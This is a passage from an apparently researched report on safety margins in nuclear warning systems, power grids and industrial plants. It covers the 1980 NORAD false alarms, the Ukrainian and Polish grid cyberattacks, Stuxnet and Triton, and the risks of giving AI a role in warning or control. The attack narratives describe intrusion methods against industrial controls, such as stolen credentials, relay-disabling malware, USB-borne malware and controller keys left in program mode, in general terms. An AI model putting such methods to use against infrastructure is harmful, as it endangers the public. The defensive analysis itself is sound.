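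A rough calculation supports their concern. Brown wrote that the right people recognized the June errors within two or three minutes. In Gates's account, a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The difference is a margin of zero to five minutes. The president's decision time had not begun on 3 June, but a margin that small would leave little time to recognize a more convincing error.

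### Why the alert went on

According to Brown, each duty officer knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false, because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the false numbers and showed no missiles. Even so, the Pentagon convened one conference 14 minutes into the incident and a higher-level one ten minutes later. A plane took off over the Pacific because a conference had met, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

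The second alarm came on the afternoon of 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as before to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and software installed after the first alarm to catch a repeat did not detect it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles and the Pentagon's showed 6. SAC sent its crews to start their engines again. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the data, and the Pentagon's conference ended within about four minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a threat assessment conference that day. This is probably a mistake, since the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) says the alarm stayed below that level.

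In SAC's defense, missiles from a submarine could arrive within minutes, so the rules required crews to prepare on any indication of attack, however unlikely. Starting engines unnecessarily did little harm, whereas missing a real warning could have meant losing the bomber force. That explains the first two minutes of each alarm, but not the extra thirteen minutes on 6 June or the upgraded conference three days earlier. Officers had procedures for responding to missiles on a screen, but apparently none for declaring the screen itself broken and stopping the response.

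NORAD and SAC later changed their procedures so that SAC would not raise its posture until NORAD expressed enough confidence in a warning or the sensors reported an attack directly. NORAD stopped using blank attack messages to test its lines, and it installed alarms that sounded whenever a real warning went out. It also added cyclic redundancy codes, a stronger error check that can detect a burst of wrong digits as well as an isolated one.

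Hart and Goldwater also worried that crews might mishandle a real attack. They noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had dismissed the data on 3 June, and asked whether the same crews could have handled an attack that began with false signals. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one, a risk that also grows when warnings are easier to reject.

### When slowness was the danger

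During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, leaders communicated too little and too late. On 26 October, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President John F. Kennedy a long private letter that pointed towards a settlement. The U.S. embassy in Moscow received it in the morning, Washington time, but the last section did not reach the State Department until about nine that evening. Before Kennedy replied, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with tougher terms. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that a Western Union messenger came by bicycle to collect his urgent telegrams. When Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, he announced it by radio, which was faster than the diplomatic channel.

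This delay gave neither side useful time to think, because each leader was considering a position that the other might already have abandoned, while ships, aircraft and troops kept moving.

The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. The hotline carried typed messages rather than speech. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate the text and consider a reply. The link removed the delay in transmission but kept a deliberate pause for thought. The governments revised the arrangement in 1971 and again in a 1976 protocol. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) says the protocol may have remained secret until 2013.

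Rapid contact also matters after a false alarm, because the other side may see the response without knowing its cause. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter five days after the November 1979 alarm, calling the alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States took almost three weeks to reply and called his message inaccurate and unacceptable. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction. An unnamed U.S. defense official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

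Fast warning had also let SAC give up a riskier practice. In the 1950s and 1960s it kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Two of these bombers crashed, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and scattered radioactive material. By 1980, Brown explained, warning was good enough to keep the bombers on the ground, and crews sometimes started the engines unnecessarily as a result. With slower warning, the Air Force would have had to leave its bombers more vulnerable or put armed ones back in the air.

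Old equipment did not make NORAD safer either. Planners conceived its computer system in 1968, but it came on line only in 1979. Hart and Goldwater blamed procurement rules written for payroll computers. GAO found no evidence for that and blamed divided management and an order to use standard military computers, which were not built for continuous, real-time work. In Bowsher (1985), *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, the head of GAO told Congress that false events were still occurring, parts were becoming obsolete, and the software was hard to change. Until a new power supply was ready, a commercial power failure could also shut down the system for five or six minutes, nearly as long as a submarine-launched missile might need to arrive.

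### Merging the sensors

An AI system for missile warning could combine satellite, radar and other data into one assessment, perhaps with a probability. It might well be more accurate than any single sensor, but the danger is that it could weaken the independent check.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor display and a summary display each wrongly show an attack on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days, though real faults are rarely completely unrelated. If one piece of software instead merges the data and drives both displays, and it also errs on one day in 1,000, both displays will be wrong together that often. The officer still has two screens but can no longer use one to check the other. An accuracy test on the merged assessment alone would not reveal this loss.

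Engineers might remove the check while fixing an apparent defect. Bowsher criticized NORAD and the other command posts for processing data differently, since they could reach different assessments from the same input. Such disagreement wastes time in a crisis. However, if every post runs the same model on the same merged data, they will all make the same mistake, and a telephone call between them won't reveal it.

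A call to NORAD resolved the false warnings in 1980 because officers there could check the sensors and report that nothing had been launched. If the assessment came from a model whose reasoning the staff could not follow, they might be able to do little more than repeat its answer. Developers would also have to train the model largely on simulations, because nobody has a record of a real mass missile attack. The November 1979 alarm came from simulated attack data that had entered the live warning system, and a model trained on similar scenarios might have classified that data as a real attack with high confidence.

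AI could also have helped with some of the alarms of that period. The radar report of 3 October 1979 came from an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. In March 1980, one of four Soviet missiles fired in a training exercise seemed for a time to be heading towards the United States. Both alarms required officers to recognize what a track showed, and a system that compared each track with thousands of earlier ones might have helped them do so sooner. It might also have shortened many of the display conferences officers held about harmless events.

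A simple program could have detected the effects of the chip failure by comparing NORAD's outgoing messages with the direct sensor data. It could have flagged the contradiction at 2:25, fourteen minutes before the first conference. Such a program would add a check without replacing an existing one, but only if modernization kept the raw sensor display, because the comparison needs two separate sources.

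If a warning leaves ten minutes and analysis takes five, cutting the analysis to one minute gives leaders nine minutes to decide instead of five. But military planners could use the four minutes saved to launch sooner, and a rival that expected this might shorten its own timetable. After the June alarms, Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, recommended a way to gain time that didn't depend on any warning being right. He wanted forces and communications that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his choosing and not "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

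### What human control has to include

Official policy keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons with people. U.S. Strategic Command, which took over SAC's nuclear role in 1992, said in 2025 that AI should help people analyze information and decide faster but should not make the decision. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 sets a U.S. policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards. It mentions how the weapons work, the validation of orders and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. It does not specifically mention the warning data on which a president would base that decision, where the errors of 1979 and 1980 occurred.

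Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, though China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The 2026 agreement, as Bessent described it, covers more decisions than the 2024 statement but sets a weaker requirement, since someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

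Even the stricter standard would not have changed much in June 1980. No computer could have launched a weapon, and people made every decision about the use of force on both days, but they still started engines twice because of a display that the sensors contradicted. A rule that a human must give the final order protects against a machine that acts alone, such as a more automated version of Perimeter, the Soviet system that could pass on launch orders if it lost contact with the country's leaders. It does much less for a president who receives a confident but mistaken assessment and has a few minutes to respond.

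To be a real check on the AI, officers would also need sensor data that it has not filtered, and a procedure for rejecting its assessment without first proving why it is wrong. But separate displays take training and time to read, and officers who can easily overrule a warning may overrule a true one. The fail-safe reviews discussed in a later section are one place to weigh these drawbacks. Instructors could also test crews in exercises that mix AI assessments the raw data contradict with others the data support, and record how often the crews choose correctly and how long they take.

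## The Ukrainian power grid attacks of 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, dispatchers' screens at three Ukrainian power companies correctly showed circuit breakers opening, but intruders had taken over the controls. This was the reverse of the false alarms of 1980, when officers had working controls but wrong information on their screens. About 225,000 customers lost power in the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand.

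### Breakers and remote control

Electricity leaves power stations at high voltage, and substations lower the voltage for the distribution grid that serves homes and businesses. Each substation connects and disconnects lines with circuit breakers, which are switches that can interrupt a very large current. If a tree falls on a line, a device called a protection relay detects the fault and opens the breaker before the equipment overheats. Customers beyond an open breaker have no power until it closes, unless the grid can supply them by another route.

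A dispatcher in a control center can see the breakers in dozens of substations and open or close one with a mouse click. The software sends the command over a network to a controller in the substation, which works the breaker. Systems like this, which use computers to operate physical equipment such as breakers, valves and pumps, are called industrial control systems. Workers at the substation can also operate a breaker directly. If the control software fails, breakers normally stay as they are and power keeps flowing. *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an early analysis by SANS, an American cybersecurity training organization, mentions many such failures that caused no outage.

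### Six hours without power

The intruders had been inside the utilities' office networks for more than six months. They had stolen staff passwords, studied how each company ran its grid and found a way into the control systems. At about 3:30 p.m. they began opening breakers with the utilities' own software. *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes operators watching their cursors move by themselves.

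The three attacks began within 30 minutes of one another, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the U.S. government's account. It now attributes them to Russian state actors. Counts of the affected substations vary. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), which SANS staff wrote with a North American industry body, gives at least 27 but describes that figure as too low. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017) gives more than 50.

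The attackers also tried to prevent a quick recovery. They wiped computers and scheduled shutdowns of backup power supplies. They ruined devices that passed commands to the substation equipment, so even dispatchers who regained their workstations could not have closed the breakers remotely.

Automated calls also jammed the telephone lines. E-ISAC thought the attackers mainly wanted to frustrate customers, but one utility, Kyivoblenergo, later said the calls had slowed its response. With its control software down, the utility needed customers to report where the power was off. Assessing the damage is the first step in restoring any grid, according to the National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017).

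When staff at one utility disabled an administrator account that the attackers were using, the attackers switched to another. One company cut off remote access, but only in time to save a single substation. Eventually the utilities took their control systems offline and relied on crews, which Whitehead and colleagues describe as the only way to restore power. Kyivoblenergo had restored power to all its customers by 6:56 p.m. SANS says restoration took three to six hours across all the affected companies, while Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) gives a time of under four hours.

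### How much the manual controls mattered

In 2016, E&E News credited "Soviet-era manual controls" with the quick recovery. There is little doubt that crews ended the blackout by closing breakers by hand, since all the detailed accounts agree, but those accounts are not fully independent. Robert M. Lee and Tim Conway helped write E-ISAC's analysis and later published their own retrospective, and the U.S. team relied on interviews because it could not review the technical evidence.

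The age of the controls probably mattered less than having people who knew where to go and what to do, because workers can usually operate a modern breaker on site too. Lee and Conway, in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, credit operators who still knew how to run the grid manually and had dealt with lightning strikes and broken equipment. Kessler (2016), in *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine*, notes that Ukrainian customers routinely lost power, particularly in winter. These outages were bad for customers, but they had probably kept repair crews in practice, which gave the grid an accidental safety margin.

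If the crews had not been able to operate the breakers by hand, they would have had to replace or bypass the ruined devices, which the manufacturer could not repair, before restoring power. Engineers might well have improvised a workaround, but the blackout could easily have lasted days.

The crews also benefited from the limits of the attack. The intruders struck the distribution grid, so the transmission grid was still live and crews only had to reconnect substations to it. The breakers still worked. E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers. A larger attack could have overwhelmed the crews, as a rough formula shows:

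Restoration time ≈ (substations ÷ crews) × hours per visit

Suppose an attack disconnects 50 substations and each visit takes three hours, including travel. Restoration takes six hours with 25 crews, who need two rounds of visits, and 15 hours with ten crews, who need five. Idaho National Laboratory uses a similar situation in a training case about a fictional country, where a utility has cut so many staff that it can send workers to only a few substations at a time.

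Marty Edwards, who led the U.S. government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier in one small region than across several states. SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually. Crews can also lose the skills manual control requires, as a later section describes.

### Almost a year without automation

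Lee and Conway object to treating the six-hour restoration as a defensive success, because the utilities went almost a year without their automation. Two months after the attack, CISA found that all three utilities were still operating under constraints.

The blackout itself caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours of lost power (225,000 customers for six hours). Neither account includes an estimate of the longer disruption that followed. But without remote control, dispatchers have to phone crews and send them by truck to find and fix ordinary faults, so customers probably waited longer for power after storms.

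Automation had also attracted the attackers. E-ISAC considered the three companies particularly interesting targets because someone could open breakers in many of their substations remotely. With less automation, the attackers could not have caused this blackout remotely, but the utilities would have responded more slowly to everyday failures.

The American experts Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman wanted to bring back older methods for the most important parts of the grid by adding people and backup controls that nobody can reprogram. They recalled "Fred", an operator who slept at the substation and changed a setting when someone asked him to. The attack also inspired a U.S. law on such backups, which a later section covers. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called the return to manual methods "a step backward" and told E&E News that companies should concentrate on better patches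 and secure code. He has a point if manual controls replace other defenses, but they are useful as a fallback when those defenses fail.

E-ISAC suggested that utilities keep remote control but restrict each workstation to the breakers in one area. This designed safety margin would prevent an intruder who took over one workstation from blacking out the whole region. E-ISAC expected attackers to respond by sending commands straight to the equipment, so the utility would also need to verify where each command came from.

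### Forty-five seconds

The attackers' dependence on manual work had limited the damage in 2015. Lee and Conway estimated that the attack took 20 people 45 minutes. By December 2016 the group had built its expertise into malicious software, known as Crashoverride or Industroyer, that could do the same work in 45 seconds. At that speed, staff would barely have time to notice the attack, let alone save a substation. According to Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, the designers also built the software as a reusable framework for attacking grids in other countries.

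Lee and Conway think that differences in equipment between sites protected infrastructure for decades, because attackers had to adapt their methods to each site. This variety was another accidental safety margin, which utilities reduced when they standardized their equipment for good operational reasons. Lee runs Dragos, which sells protection against such attacks. The 45-second figure covers only the final step, not the preparation.

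The 2016 attack used a faster tool than the 2015 attack but caused a shorter blackout. At 11:53 p.m. on 17 December 2016, one transmission substation in the Kyiv region lost power. The utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power in 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018). The outage lasted about an hour and a quarter. It cut off about 200 megawatts of demand, compared with more than 130 megawatts in 2015, but affected fewer customers.

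The outage was short partly because of the attackers' mistakes. They tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but compromised fewer than they intended, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. As a result, crews had to restore one substation instead of dozens.

### A trap for the repair crews

Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos, later argued that the attackers had planned to use the manual recovery to destroy equipment. The software opened breakers, then deleted files to hamper the control system. It also included a tool for disabling protection relays. If that tool had worked, crews would have closed the breakers by hand without knowing that the relays could no longer stop excessive current. A surge could then have damaged the transmission equipment, and replacing it might have taken months.

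The evidence for this plan is indirect, because it comes from the software and the order of its steps, but it is fairly persuasive. A relay on a dead line has little to do until the power returns, so disabling relays during a blackout makes most sense as preparation for when crews restore power. Dragos describes the outage as only an initial step towards possible physical destruction.

The relay tool failed because its code contained errors. Slowik was unsure that it would have caused damage even if it had worked, because other safeguards might have intervened. But a utility that suspects this kind of attack has to check its relays before closing any breakers, so it loses some of the speed that made manual recovery valuable in 2015.

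### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and cold weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and two plants that produce heat and electricity. The British government and the European Union attributed the campaign to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026).

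CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, published its findings in two parts. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* covers the farms and the larger heat plant, and the *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* covers the smaller plant.

| Target | What the attackers did | What kept running | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar farms | Destroyed remote-control equipment | Electricity generation | The farms could generate without remote commands |
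| Larger heat plant, almost half a million customers | Tried to erase computers | Heat supply | Security software blocked the attack |
| Smaller heat plant, 50,000 residents | Stopped a steam turbine and water treatment | Heat and electricity supply to customers | Staff reset the controllers and reloaded backups |

The farms kept running for much the same reason that a distribution grid can keep working without its control software. But the attackers might have been able to disrupt generation with the access they had, so the outcome depended partly on what they chose to damage.

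Losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time, according to CERT Polska. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that a senior minister had said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. That is roughly the number of customers who get heat from the larger plant.

Kessler predicted in 2016 that a grid with many small generators would be much harder to black out than one built around large power plants. The Polish attack partly supports this. The farms were too small to bring down the grid, but many used the same devices with the same factory-set passwords, so the attackers could repeat their work from site to site, and they appear to have automated some of it. Where a control computer had a different password, they failed to get in and the computer survived.

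Modern security software protected the larger heat plant, and staff at the smaller one shortened the outage by resetting the controllers. Old technology does not explain either outcome. The staff began recovery about half an hour after the attack, while the intruder was still in the network, and initially blamed the shutdown on a contractor's mistake. The resets also erased records that investigators needed. The intruder had reached the smaller plant from a wind farm through a private cellular network that connected both sites to a grid operator. The next section covers other networks that were less isolated than their owners believed.

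### When the grid cannot wait for a crew

Ukrainian crews had hours to work because a distribution grid needs little adjustment once its breakers are closed. Crews driving to substations could not balance the power system as a whole, because supply has to match demand from second to second. If a large power station fails, the frequency of the alternating current begins to fall. Automatic controls elsewhere raise output within seconds, and if that is not enough, relays disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid.

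Conventional power stations provide an accidental safety margin because their heavy turbines and generators keep spinning for a while after a disturbance, which slows the fall in frequency and gives the automatic controls more time. Solar panels and batteries have no spinning mass. Engineers can program batteries to respond in a fraction of a second, often faster than a conventional power station, but someone has to design, buy and test that response.

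An attack like the one in Poland could also do more damage to a grid that relies on automation to balance supply and demand. On a sunny day with low demand, the grid operator may need hundreds of solar farms to reduce their output. If it lost contact with them, workers could not reach every site in time. A better fallback than sending workers would be local equipment that measures the grid's frequency and adjusts output without a network connection.

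AI mostly has an advisory role in grid control rooms. Operators use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and some are testing software that suggests actions to dispatchers. When a forecast is wrong, operators usually have time to call on reserve power. An AI system with permission to operate breakers could make a mistake much faster, and an intruder who took it over could operate them too. The attackers in 2015 needed no flaw in the breaker controls because the software, as Lee and Conway point out, was supposed to be able to open breakers.

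AI could also help defend the grid. Monitoring software might detect breakers opening at several substations with no fault on the lines, and block further commands within seconds. In 2015, one utility disabled the first compromised account about 40 minutes after the attacks began. A simpler protection would limit how many breakers any person or program can open in a minute. This would slow an attack even if the monitoring software failed to detect it, but dispatchers would need a secure way to override the limit when they must disconnect customers quickly to prevent a wider blackout.

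## Isolated industrial networks and how they were breached

The intruders in Ukraine and Poland reached the equipment remotely, over networks. An air gap removes that route, but people still carry files and laptops into the plant. Attackers relied on this to reach the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The attackers at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 didn't need to, because the safety equipment was on a network they could reach.

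### Why older plants stood alone

Early industrial control systems had little to connect to. Operators who needed a pump's readings worked on site, and controllers often used a manufacturer's own protocol, which office computers could not read. Engineers also kept parts of a plant separate so that a fault in one would not spread to the next. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide from the U.S. cybersecurity agency and its partners, describes this separation as a core principle of plant design for decades. ("Operational technology" covers industrial control systems and similar equipment, such as building controls.) The separation also gave plants a safety margin against hackers, though mostly by accident.

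Designers who expected only trusted staff to reach the equipment saw little need for passwords. Most industrial networks still run without authentication or encryption, according to CISA, so a controller will often obey a correctly formed command whoever sent it. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a technical analysis of the Natanz attack, argued that the worst weaknesses in industrial controllers are intended features, which manufacturers cannot fix quickly.

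An air gap prevents an outsider from logging in with a stolen password, the method the attackers used in Ukraine. It also blocks malware that spreads only over networks. An attacker who does get malware across the gap can't easily see what it is doing or send it new instructions.

### What still gets across

In a column for Communications of the ACM, the controls engineer Eric Byres listed what a working plant needs from outside: corrected control logic from a consultant, software patches, antivirus updates, and a better recipe from the laboratory. Staff who cannot download these bring them in on a USB stick or a laptop, or someone installs a modem so that a supplier can dial in and help. The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in 2003, got into several control systems that way. A modem is easy to forget because it may sit unused for years and never appear on a network diagram.

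Laptops are a particular problem because industrial controllers have no screen or keyboard, so engineers write the control program on an ordinary Windows computer and then load it onto the controller. Langner wrote that in 2013 many controllers were not on any network, and an engineer could configure them only by plugging in a cable. That stops a remote attacker from reaching the controller directly, but the engineer's laptop may have been on many other networks. If it belongs to a contractor, it has probably been used at other companies' plants too.

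Isolation also hinders defenders. Most modern security software for individual computers relies on a connection to its vendor's servers, and isolated plants often prohibit that connection. CISA suggests an intermediate server that downloads updates and passes them to the isolated network. Without something like it, staff have to carry in every update by hand, and known flaws stay unpatched longer. That delay becomes more dangerous as AI gets better at finding software flaws (covered in a later section).

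### What isolation cost the attackers at Natanz

Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges at Natanz by tampering with their controls. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that the CIA and Mossad asked Dutch intelligence for help in 2004. An Iranian engineer the Dutch had already recruited got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company, and he passed on information that the developers needed. The attack began to cause setbacks in 2007.

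The Times of Israel reported that one source called the engineer "the most important way of getting the virus into Natanz". A 2024 investigation by the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant pointed to a different courier, but Langner objected to part of that account, arguing that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet" (SecurityWeek).

Langner based his own reconstruction on the software. Someone had to install the first version of Stuxnet directly on a computer, probably an engineer's laptop, or pass it on in an infected file on a USB stick. A later version could copy itself within trusted networks and through USB sticks, so Langner inferred that the attackers had lost their direct access to the people who serviced the plant. The new version spread by using several previously unknown flaws in Windows, which made it much more conspicuous. Contractors carried it to their other clients, it reached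 roughly 100,000 computers around the world, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010. The plant's isolation probably helped to expose Stuxnet, although it had not kept it out.

The attackers also needed to know how Iran ran its centrifuges. Langner concluded that they must have tested the software on a working set of the same machines filled with real uranium gas. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, attributed most of the expense to this kind of intelligence. Engineers pass on much of what they know about running a plant without writing it down, so the attackers needed human spies as well as hackers.

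Isolation accounts for only some of these costs.

| What the attackers needed | Would they have needed it if the plant had been online? |
|---|---|
| A person or laptop to carry the software in | Probably not |
| A version that spread by itself once direct access was lost | Probably not |
| Knowledge of how the staff ran the centrifuges | Yes |
| A realistic test rig | Yes, for damage this precise |
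| Concealment, well over half of the development cost by Langner's estimate | Yes, if they wanted the damage to look like bad luck |

Estimates of the total development cost are uncertain. SecurityWeek reported de Volkskrant's claim that Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, had put it at $1 billion to $2 billion, but two experienced malware researchers doubted that figure.

It is also unclear how much the attackers gained for the money they spent. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual rate of breakage would explain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) identifies Stuxnet as a possible cause. Slayton estimated that the attack delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months, and thought it had probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. Langner estimated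 a delay of two years. He believed that the attackers had deliberately limited the damage, since Iran had more centrifuges in storage than in operation and could have replaced them all.

### The key at Petro Rabigh

Large chemical plants have a second set of controllers, called the safety system, that acts only if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. It then shuts the process down automatically. At Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, attackers tried to reprogram the safety system with software now known as Triton. If they had disabled it, the plant could have released toxic gas or exploded.

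The Triton attackers had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022). E&E News reported that a badly configured firewall had let them in. The security company Dragos found that the plant had connected its safety system to its operations network, against best practice (Automation World, *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*). Triton therefore did not have to cross an air gap.

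Each safety controller also had a physical key switch on the front. In the "run" position, the switch blocks changes to the controller's program, and an engineer has to turn the key to "program" to make one. According to E&E News, someone had left at least six controllers in "program", and these were the only ones the attackers could overwrite. This is unusually direct evidence of what would have stopped an attack. The podcast Darknet Diaries puts the walk from the control room to the controllers at ten minutes. Its host's guess that staff left the keys in "program" out of laziness is plausible.

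The key switch was designed as a safety margin, but it failed because nobody made sure that staff used it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security later advised plants to remove the key and to show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. The alarm costs little, and staff don't have to walk to the controller to check its mode.

A different designed safety margin worked on the evening of 4 August 2017, when the safety system's code failed an internal check and the system shut down part of the plant. E&E News describes this as a last-gasp effort to prevent an explosion, but it also reports that engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual. The fault was in the safety controllers, and public accounts don't suggest that the process was about to run out of control. The plant lost more than a week of production.

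Luck also contributed, since the attackers apparently had not meant to trigger a shutdown and wanted to keep their access for later. Their mistakes had already tripped a safety controller in June. Specialists from its manufacturer, Schneider Electric, took it away for testing and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted with the intruders still inside. In 2020, the U.S. Treasury attributed the attack to a Russian government research institute.

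Jeffries and colleagues point out that a safety system can also use relays, simple electrical switches wired together to make the decision. A relay has no program, so an intruder on the network can't rewrite it. Many older plants have such systems, and owners who replace them with programmable ones may give up this protection without noticing. They usually have decent reasons for the change, since relay logic is laborious to modify and reports little about its own faults.

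### Myth or obstacle

Byres called the air gap a fairy tale. He argued that cutting the network cable only moves the traffic onto laptops and USB sticks, which are harder to manage and just as easy to infect. He quoted a Siemens security director who had said much the same. His best evidence came from Sean McGurk, a former U.S. Department of Homeland Security official whose teams had never found a control network fully separated from the office network in hundreds of assessments at private companies. They found an average of 11 direct connections, and as many as 250.

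Neither McGurk's figures nor internet scans, the usual alternative, can show how many plants are truly isolated. McGurk's figures are more than a decade old and cover companies that had an assessment, which may not be typical. They also count links to office networks, not to the internet. Scans count only equipment that responds over the public internet. A scan would probably have missed the route into Petro Rabigh, which ran through the office network, and no scan can find a laptop that a contractor carries into a plant.

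The critics' second complaint is that isolation leads people to neglect security. Byres cited a security executive who considered an operator's belief that the system is isolated more dangerous than any software flaw. The equipment without passwords is good evidence of this neglect, because its designers left out protections they expected never to need.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Byres used "air gap" for the belief that a system can be completely cut off, which is false because a single USB stick can bridge the gap. Defenders of air gaps make the narrower claim that removing the network connection makes attacks harder. A contributor to ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, contrasted the "enormous Stuxnet operation" with the "rather cheap" measures that protected an isolated plant. That contrast needs qualifying, because by Slayton's argument much of Stuxnet's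 expense came from the difficulty of damaging machinery precisely, which attackers would also have faced at a connected plant.

The defenders' better argument concerns scale. Langner, like Lee and Conway, warned that standard equipment lets attackers reuse a method from site to site. The cost of a campaign is then roughly:

Campaign cost ≈ development cost + (number of sites × cost of entry per site)

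Isolation does little to deter a government that wants to attack one particular plant, as at Natanz, but it does much more to prevent a cheap attack on a whole industry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developing an attack costs $5 million, getting into a connected plant costs $10,000, and getting someone into an isolated one costs $500,000. Attacking a single plant then costs $5.01 million if it is connected and $5.5 million if it is isolated, or about 10% more. Attacking 100 plants costs $6 million if they are connected and $55 million if they are isolated.

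However, the formula assumes that each entry takes the attacker separate effort. A contractor who services twenty isolated plants can infect all of them with one laptop, and Stuxnet spread to networks its makers had no interest in. The benefit of isolation therefore depends heavily on how a plant handles visitors' equipment. The most defensible position seems to be that separating networks is good in itself but not sufficient, a view Langner expressed even though he was scathing about air gaps as a remedy for Stuxnet.

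### The connections that AI needs

Industrial AI gives owners a new reason to connect isolated networks. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain, describes the main uses. Most involve predictive models that help detect early signs of a fault or estimate when a machine will need maintenance. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly used on the business side, sometimes with data exported from the plant. A few modern controllers run small models themselves.

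These uses need different connections, some of which can be one-way. A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, for example a fiber with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other. No command can come back through it, even if an intruder controls everything on the far side.

| What the AI needs | Direction | Can the connection be one-way? |
|---|---|---|
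| Live sensor data | Out of the plant | Yes |
| Remote computing | Data out, results back | Yes, if staff read the results outside the control network and decide what to do |
| Model updates | Into the plant | Yes, but a malicious or faulty update gets in too |
| Authority to act | Readings out, commands in | No, unless the model runs inside the plant, where it needs no outside connection |

In the guidance, CISA favors the first arrangement, advising owners to push data out of the plant for the AI to use without giving the AI lasting access to the control network. In one example, an imaginary company wants near-real-time processing to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. A forecast that far ahead would lose little if staff checked the data and sent it in a daily batch. Many maintenance projects could probably manage without a live connection.

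Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may require the internet to function, so an owner who doesn't check could end an air gap by installing a replacement part. CISA tells owners to ask whether a product can work on the premises without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and to insist on being able to switch the AI features off.

A one-way connection also doesn't keep a plant's information secret. To train a model, a company gathers years of readings, network diagrams and its operators' experience in one place. The agencies warn that attackers could use such a collection to plan more precise damage. Slayton thought the need for this kind of knowledge made Stuxnet so expensive. The knowledge was scattered among people who had never written it down, which created an accidental safety margin. An AI project can remove that margin even if no command ever enters the plant.

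An AI connection is most dangerous when it lets the AI act directly on the controls, because problems can then escalate before operators notice. CISA recommends limiting such control when no human is in the loop, and warns that coupling automated actions more tightly raises the risk of cascading failure. It also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant. An AI that can rewrite control programs needs controllers that accept changes from the network, so the owner would have to leave the controller's key in the position that let the Triton attackers in at Petro Rabigh.

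All of this advice is voluntary. The guidance also tells owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job.

### Zero trust and the emergency disconnection

Zero trust is an approach to security in which the system checks every access request, even those from inside the network, and its designers assume that an intruder has already got in. In April 2026, CISA and four U.S. departments and agencies, including the Department of War and the FBI, explained how to apply it to industrial equipment. They told buyers to avoid products that "assume security through air-gapping or segmented architecture alone", because attackers can exploit a false sense of isolation.

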